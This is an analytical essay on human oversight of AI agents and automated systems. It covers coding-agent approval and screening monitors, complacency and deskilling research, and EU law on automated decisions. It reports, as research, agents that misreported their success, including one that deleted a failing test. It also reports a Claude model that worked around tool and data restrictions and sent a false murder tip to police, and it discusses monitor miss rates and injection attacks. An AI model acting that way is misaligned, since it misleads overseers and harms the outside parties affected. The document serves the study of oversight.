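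| Arrangement | Requests to the developer | Automated share of actions | When the developer can stop a bad upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60 | 0% | Beforehand |
| Approve risky actions only | 3 | 95% | Beforehand |
| Review the finished work | 0 | 100% | Only afterwards |

If each action takes the agent 10 seconds and each approval takes the developer 5 seconds, approving every action adds 5 minutes to a 10-minute task. If the developer is busy with something else and takes two minutes to notice each request, the delays add another two hours.

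The capacity argument applies when the developer runs several agents at once. If the developer approves every action, each agent works for 10 seconds and then waits 5 seconds for approval, so three agents take up all of the developer's time. If the developer approves only risky actions, a task takes 615 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, so the developer could in principle keep up with about 40 agents.

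### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how Claude Code's users handled this choice in late 2025 and early 2026. It measures work in turns, each of which starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
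| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The two trends are compatible. A user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one when the request appears. If they let the agent run without asking, they have to interrupt to stop it. Experienced users therefore move from being "in the loop", approving each action, to being "on the loop", supervising the agent and stepping in when needed.

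Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Some of the rise would happen even if they watched no more closely, because they switch off approvals more often. If sessions are similar in length, this change alone could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 1% of turns in sessions with approvals and 21% in sessions without them. That gap is very large, so experienced users have probably also changed how they supervise.

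Many of the times users interrupt Claude Code have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it.

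Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January, then became somewhat shorter. Few people could watch attentively for that long if little was happening, according to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. But the length of a turn doesn't show whether the user was watching.

Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This is unusually direct evidence that people become less involved as complexity grows, although Anthropic rated the complexity of tasks, not of systems. One of its explanations is the capacity argument that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Another is that experienced users,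 who give agents more freedom, may also give them harder tasks.

The remaining 33% is not the share of work that was automated, because "involvement" covers more than approving an action, and a customer may review the work later where Anthropic can't see it. Claude itself classified the data, and Anthropic could only partly check the classifications. The figures also cover only one company's models. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

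### Why people nearly always say yes

When Claude Code asks permission, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The acceptance rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will accept 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which is more informative. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command, and it arrives before they have clicked through dozens of requests. But users could also be rejecting plans out of taste, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how many dangerous commands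 they miss.

Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the computer would not run. A second AI model judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

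| | Screening model blocked it | Screening model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model stopped 89%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The testers' rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the 60-action task, the upload comes last, after the developer has answered 59 requests.

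These results probably understate how well human approval works in the most important cases. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and an engineer working on a live customer database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. Even so, developers would have to do several times better than the testers to match the model.

### A second model that approves actions

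Anthropic made that change on 14 August 2026, when screening by a second model became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them within the project without approval, because edits are easy to undo. Most other actions go to the screening model. Of the 60 actions in the example, 48 would go ahead at once and the other 12 would go to the model.

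The model is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and the model reasons more carefully about anything the filter flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

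When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most blocks mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a model with these error rates blocks about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. For this reason, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue after a block instead of ending the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

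OpenAI introduced a similar system in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI.

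| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| A second agent approved the action | 713 |
| The second agent refused, and Codex found another way | 4 |
| The second agent refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, people would have decided on 720 of these actions, and 92.8% would have been automated. With the second agent, people decided on 3, and 99.97% were automated. Few changes in the other systems moved decisions from people to machines so quickly.

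The argument for separate roles is that training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which pushes it to treat an approval as another obstacle, while the second agent only has to judge whether an action should go ahead. The second agent correctly refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did too much. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, partly because the second agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

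Some requests still go to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user has to approve access before Codex can operate another application on the user's computer.

The evidence that screening prevents harm in real use is weaker than the test results. Among Claude Code sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. A second model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that weren't flagged.

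Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated its system. The newer Claude models resisted more than 99.9% of attempts even without auto mode, so most of their advantage came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode's screening.

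Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents worsens this decline in oversight. They summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", which extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants.

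An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and within the plan. The material they must check is long, arrives quickly and is spread over several parts of the system. People cope by approving steps out of habit and relying on shortcuts. The developers in the Microsoft interviews, for example, took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. They also write less code themselves, so they lose the skill needed to notice mistakes, and beginners may never acquire it.

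Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts this as success, training can favour confident summaries over ones that invite scrutiny. The developer then unintentionally makes the next version harder to supervise.

They propose six groups of remedies and recommend combining them.

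| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents the changes together for review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to test whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the work without AI |
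| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work |

Practicing without AI resembles Bainbridge's advice for plant operators. Planting errors resembles Anthropic's experiment, but gives an employer results about its own staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike friction, so a company that adds it risks losing them to a competitor.

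One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts on the person's authority. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem. They agree that both would help, but argue that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead an attentive person. They also reject the idea that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, because developers have not shown that models can be that reliable, and much of the training depends on the same human judgments.

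The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. The testers' decline within a session supports the claim about fatigue, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, because a rest might restore their attention. Some of the evidence for a lasting loss comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Experiments on automation bias provide firmer evidence about how people supervise machines.

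### Limits instead of requests

The opposing view is that constant approval adds little safety and can even reduce it. Trębacz and colleagues point out that frustrated users switch to an unrestricted mode, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar doubts among security specialists, as companies prepare to deploy thousands of agents.

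On this view, people should focus on what an agent can access, whether its actions can be undone and what it has produced. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company runs Codex in a bounded environment, where everyday actions go ahead freely and higher-risk ones stop for review.

In the example, the developer could give the agent a separate copy of the shop's program and no password for the live system. The agent could download packages only from an approved list, and upload its change to a holding area where a colleague would check it before it reached the team's copy. None of the 60 actions would then need advance approval, and discarding the copy would undo most mistakes. The automated share would be 100%, but people would still make the most important decision, whether the shop should use the change.

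This arrangement depends on most actions being reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If those actions were evenly spread, there would still be about one for every two tasks of 60 actions. Requests to a person are most useful for these actions, and people have more reason to read each request if they receive one a day rather than a hundred.

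Limits also have to be right before the agent starts. In the Kiro interruption at Amazon, the permissions were too broad, and a review of the finished work would have come too late.

Review can fail when an agent's report doesn't match what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one case, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A reviewer who read only the report, or only checked that the remaining tests passed, would have missed the deletion. Reviewers need to inspect the agent's changes or use software that compares its report with the record of its actions.

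Mitchell and colleagues also recommend fixed limits, automatic checks and review in batches. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will remain able to review the work. A sandbox still works if developers lose some of their skill, but they need that skill to review a complicated change, so relying on review makes practice more important.

### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent's actions are harder to undo when they affect somebody else's website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

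Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through their tip website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched a description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

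Anthropic, assessing its own product, said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considered them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and people who review it later can't unsend it.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access protects outside websites even when nobody is watching the agent. But tests without the live web are less like the conditions in which customers use agents, so they may miss behaviour that appears only in those conditions.

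## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A supervisor improves a machine's results by correcting its mistakes and worsens them by overruling it when it is right. Suppose a machine decides correctly with probability p, and a person corrects a fraction c of its mistakes but spoils a fraction w of its correct decisions. Together they are right with probability

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The person helps only if (1 − p)c is larger than pw, where p is the share of decisions the machine gets right, c is the share of its mistakes the person corrects, and w is the share of its correct decisions the person spoils. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the person corrects half of its mistakes, the person can spoil up to 5.6% of the correct decisions before doing net harm. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person still corrects half of its mistakes, the limit is 0.5%.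 The supervisor must therefore be more careful when the machine is better, unless the machine's rare mistakes do much more damage than the supervisor's. Psychologists have been measuring how many mistakes supervisors catch since long before current AI models existed.

### Noticing that a machine has failed

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Each person steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. The program corrected most of these faults, but when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

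In every ten-minute block, the program caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. People with the steady and alternating programs did about equally well in the first block, but in each of the other 11, those with the alternating program noticed significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block, they caught more than 80% of these faults, while people with a steady program continued to do poorly. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the people who had used a steady program improved but never caught up with those who had used the alternating one.

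People whose program always caught 9 faults did no better than people whose program always caught 14, even though one would expect frequent failures to keep people alert. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine early and stop revising that judgment if the machine's behaviour doesn't change. The experiment had so few people in each group that it could have missed a moderate difference.

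*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people in all. People whose only task was watching the gauges noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. Steady reliability made people worse at noticing failures only when they had other work, and only after about 20 minutes. A developer who starts a coding agent and then turns to something else is in a similar position. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about the limit Bainbridge gave for effective visual attention, so people with nothing else to do might still miss failures over a full shift.

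Results outside the laboratory vary more. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes findings about drivers of partly automated cars. Some researchers found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, but the evidence on mental workload is mixed.

### Missed events and bad advice

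*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft, watched gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another six. Its users knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

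The table shows the average number of correct responses. The third-row figure for students without the aid can be calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid says nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

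Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these mistakes. But students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for a task tended to make more mistakes of both kinds.

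Even so, the aid improved the overall score. Its users handled about 11 more events correctly where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. This comparison counts every event equally. If mistakes on the 12 events where the aid failed had been 1.8 times as serious as other mistakes, the aid would have made no overall difference, and if they had been more serious than that, it would have done harm. In a cockpit or a power station, the events that an alarm system misses could easily be that much more serious.

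The students had nothing at stake, and their aid failed far more often than most industrial equipment does. But experts make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

### When the machine also chooses the action

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and the results from worst to best. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

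| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but made performance worse when people had to take over after a failure. The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing a machine that only gathers and analyses information with one that also selects an action, where the average was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work by hand after a failure.

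The likely reason is that choosing an action makes people work out what is happening. People also remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Someone who receives a recommendation can approve it without working out what is happening, and then has no clear picture of the situation when the machine stops.

Supervision can get worse before any decisions are automated. When a computer only suggests actions, the automated share of decisions is still 0%, but the person who decides no longer has to come up with the action.

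The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. Most of the 18 also used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that such results apply to complex workplaces. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they consider the behaviour of complex systems essentially unpredictable. If so, a student's performance with four gauges may be a poor guide to an operator's performance in a control room. The direction of the results fits the Air France 447 accident, but a single accident can't confirm a general pattern.

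### Losing a skill

A person who takes over badly after an hour of automation may only have lost track of the situation. Skill loss lasts longer and is harder to study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a higher rate reduces the risk of later cancer and death. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

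Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations without AI, by 19 experienced doctors.

| | Examinations without AI | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But other changes between the two periods could have contributed. The time of year was different, and detection may already have been falling.

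The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk patients, and that their skill never changes. If high-risk patients make up 54% of examinations without AI in the first period and 30% in the second, the detection rate falls from 28.5% to 22.5%, almost exactly as it did in Poland. This could happen if doctors began to use the AI mainly for high-risk patients, though such a large shift would probably be noticeable. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after adjusting for other factors, but they could adjust only for factors that had been recorded.

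An experiment could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then comparing both groups without it. A lower rate among doctors who had used AI might still reflect a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which could fade faster than a loss of skill.

Beginners may respond differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that learning with AI improved trainees' later examinations. Beginners could learn what to look for from the software's marks, while experts who rely on them may search less thoroughly. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so it has similar weaknesses to the Polish study.

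### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to lose performance on tasks that involved making a decision, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They also tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

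The formula at the start of this section suggests why. When the machine is better, there are few mistakes for the person to correct and many correct decisions they could wrongly change. The formula also applies to current models, but the averages may not, because the experiments date from 2020 to 2023.

In Anthropic's 2026 experiment on coding agents, a screening model stopped nearly every dangerous command that the human testers stopped. People who catch the same mistakes as a machine add little, even if they never raise a false alarm. They would add more by catching the kinds of mistakes the machine tends to miss.

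In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat outperforming both the person and the machine working alone as a harder goal than taking over when the AI fails or detecting its errors. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

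### What helps supervisors

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked with the aid either alone or in pairs. None significantly reduced the number of events the students missed, and only one reduced how often they followed wrong advice.

| Remedy | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|
| A second person watches the displays | No significant effect |
| The word "Verify" appears with each recommendation | No significant effect |
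| Instructions say users must check each recommendation | No significant effect |
| Training explains both kinds of mistake and how to avoid them | Fell from 3.8 to 2.6 times out of 6 |

On average the students missed 31% of the events that the aid didn't announce. The result for pairs is surprising because if two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10%. But the pairs shared a screen, and the second person also had multiplication problems to solve. Two robotaxi agents who answer a question without seeing each other's answers should come closer to independence.

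Accurate independent information wasn't enough either, since the students had it in front of them and still followed the aid. The information might help more if people used it before seeing the aid's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own judgment first, which would require them to do this. Skitka's remedies didn't include such a step.

Another of their proposals is to plant errors. The 1992 gauge experiment gives this some indirect support, because people noticed more failures when the failure rate changed. When the rate stayed constant, people whose program missed 7 of the 16 faults in every block were no more alert than those whose program missed 2. An employer who plants errors should therefore probably vary how often they appear.

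There is less evidence on practice without the machine. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults work manually for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then manually for another ten. They found no lasting drop in performance when people took the task back. Short turns with the machine seem safe, and mixing them with manual work may prevent some of the problems. The experiment doesn't show that occasional practice can restore a skill after months without use.

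A supervisor's method also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check the grades that an AI system built on OpenAI's o4-mini had given to students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. The study used design workshops, so it is better evidence of what supervisors want than of what catches the most errors.

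Some errors are almost impossible to see one case at a time. If an AI grader is slightly too harsh on one type of answer, each grade may look reasonable, but comparing thousands of them could reveal the pattern. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for monitoring results over time and then changing the system. The supervisor makes decisions about policy rather than individual cases, so a few seconds of inattention matter less.

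### Complex tasks and complex systems

In a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms, Rost and Stephany (2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*) found that managers were less ready to turn to AI for complex work, the opposite of what one might expect if complexity leads to automation. The managers imagined that their firm needed more long-term capacity for work that beginners usually do. A random 730 of them read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data and answering recurring customer enquiries. The other 705 read about tasks that required judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

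The managers then answered two questions on scales from 1 to 5. In the table, each figure for complex tasks is the average for standardised tasks plus the estimated effect.

| Question | Standardised tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the firm to use AI instead of hiring a beginner? | 3.21 | 2.67 |
| How important is it that a person reviews the AI's results? | 4.32 | 4.47 |

Complexity lowered managers' willingness to replace a hire by 0.54 points, which moved the average from just above the middle of the scale to just below it. The effect on their ratings of oversight was much smaller, partly because those ratings were already close to the maximum.

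Random assignment makes it likely that the descriptions caused these differences. But the managers were answering a hypothetical question, and a real decision would also depend on wages, applicants and the cost of the software. They were also choosing between AI and an extra employee, which is not quite the same as choosing who makes each decision, because a new employee might use AI for most of the work.

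In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, by contrast, people were less involved in highly complex tasks than in simple ones. Those customers had already given the task to an agent, whereas the German managers were deciding whether to use AI at all. Complexity may make people less willing to hand over a task and make it harder for them to follow every step once they have.

Neither result is a direct test of the claim that machines make a larger share of decisions as systems grow more complex. Rost and Stephany varied how much judgment a task takes, but most decisions in a complex system can be simple. A relay on a power grid, for example, only compares a measurement with a limit, however large the grid is.

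The two kinds of complexity can have opposite effects on the share of work that is automated. Suppose that 98% of a firm's customer enquiries are routine and 2% need judgment. At 100 enquiries a day, staff can answer them all. At 10,000 a day, the firm automates the routine ones and staff answer the other 200. The automated share has risen from 0% to 98%, but further growth won't raise it unless machines take over the difficult enquiries too. If growth also makes a larger proportion of enquiries difficult, for instance because customers' orders start to affect one another, the automated share could fall.

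A survey could test the main claim more directly by describing the same simple task to every manager and varying only the number of cases and how much they affect one another. In Rost and Stephany's study, about 31% of managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, compared with 25% for experienced staff, although most expected no effect on either. Beginners often gain experience through routine tasks, so firms that automate those tasks may need another way to train the people who will judge the difficult cases.

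## European law on automated decisions, and who answers for them

The experiments show that a person who supervises a machine may add little to its decisions. Under European law, that person's presence can still change the rights of the people those decisions affect. Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. The bank buys a credit score from an agency, whose software estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The score is low, and the bank refuses the loan.

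### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Under the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), this rule is a prohibition in principle, although it sounds like a right that people have to claim. A company can therefore break it even if nobody complains. The bank may automate the refusal only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents.

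A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, present their view and contest the refusal. The applicant is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights don't necessarily keep the share of automated decisions low. If the bank automates 1,000 refusals and 30 applicants ask for a review, the other 970 refusals stand without human review.

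### When a credit score is itself the decision

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

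If the court had accepted that last point, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it hadn't made, and a lender generally doesn't know how an agency calculates its scores. The court therefore ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases".

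Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding that the bank relies strongly on the score. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. The court gave no percentage at which a bank's reliance becomes strong.

A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that a bank relies on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 950 of them without seeing the score, because their incomes were too low, the score made little difference. If the staff would have refused only 600, the score changed the result for about 370 people. The bank could find out how much the score matters by having staff assess a sample of applications before they see it.

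The ruling covers a kind of automation that can be absent from a count of automated decisions. A score belongs to the analysis stage, and the bank still chooses whether to lend. But if the bank nearly always follows the score, automating the analysis effectively automates the lending decision too.

An agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. Germany has a law on credit scores, but the referring court seriously doubted that it was enough, because it regulates only the use of a score, not its creation.

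### The clerk who signs every refusal

Suppose the bank uses its own scoring software and has a clerk confirm each refusal. No refusal takes effect until the clerk confirms it, so the clerk is in the loop and the refusal is not counted as an automated decision. Article 22 may still apply, depending on what the clerk does.

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except for a person who rubber-stamps its output. Wagner worries that companies can add such a person to avoid the rules on automated decisions. One of Wagner's examples is a police officer who searches the air passengers an algorithm picks out. The officer may be free to ignore a suggestion in theory, but in practice is expected to follow it, and is personally liable for a wrongful search.

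Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to the clerk.

| Criterion | Suggests a rubber stamp | Suggests a real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 400 files a day, or 72 seconds each | Enough time to read the file |
| Qualification | No training in lending | Knows how to assess a borrower |
| Liability | Takes the blame if the software is wrong | Liability matches the clerk's control |
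| Support | Left alone with a demanding task | Has help and can keep up the work |
| Adaptation | Works at the software's pace | The software suits the clerk's work |
| Information | Sees only the score | Sees everything relevant |
| Agency | Almost never disagrees | Can change the result and regularly does |

The last criterion can mislead for the same reason that acceptance rates for coding agents can. If the software is right 99% of the time, even a careful clerk will rarely disagree with it. The liability criterion can also mislead, since surgeons carry a lot of liability but still make real decisions. The list is most useful when several criteria support the same conclusion.

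The EU's data protection authorities had already taken a similar view. In guidance that Wagner quotes, they require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this reading, Article 22 still applies to the bank even though it employs the clerk, who has 72 seconds and only a score to look at. The loophole is smaller in law than in practice, because an applicant who receives a signed letter can't see how long the clerk spent on it.

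| How the bank refuses the loan | Automated decision for counting? | Likely answer under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses by itself | Yes | Solely automated |
| Clerk signs without reading | No | Solely automated, because the clerk's role is a token |
| Clerk assesses the file and can change the result | No | Not solely automated |
| Clerk nearly always follows an outside agency's score | No | The agency's score is itself a solely automated decision |

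The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states dropped the change in an early compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Their governments agreed a position on the wider data protection reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the existing rule remained in force.

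### What the AI Act asks of overseers

While Article 22 of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including those used to assess people's credit. The Act divides this work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Who | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Provider (the company that makes the scoring software) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively; build in oversight measures or specify measures for the bank |
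| Deployer (the bank) | Give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Overseer (the clerk) | Be in a position to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it |

INNOQ's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law, includes the duty to design for effective oversight. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision on measures the provider leaves to the deployer. The bank's duty comes from Article 26, set out in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Article 14 describes what the provider must enable the clerk to do, but places no direct duty on the clerk.

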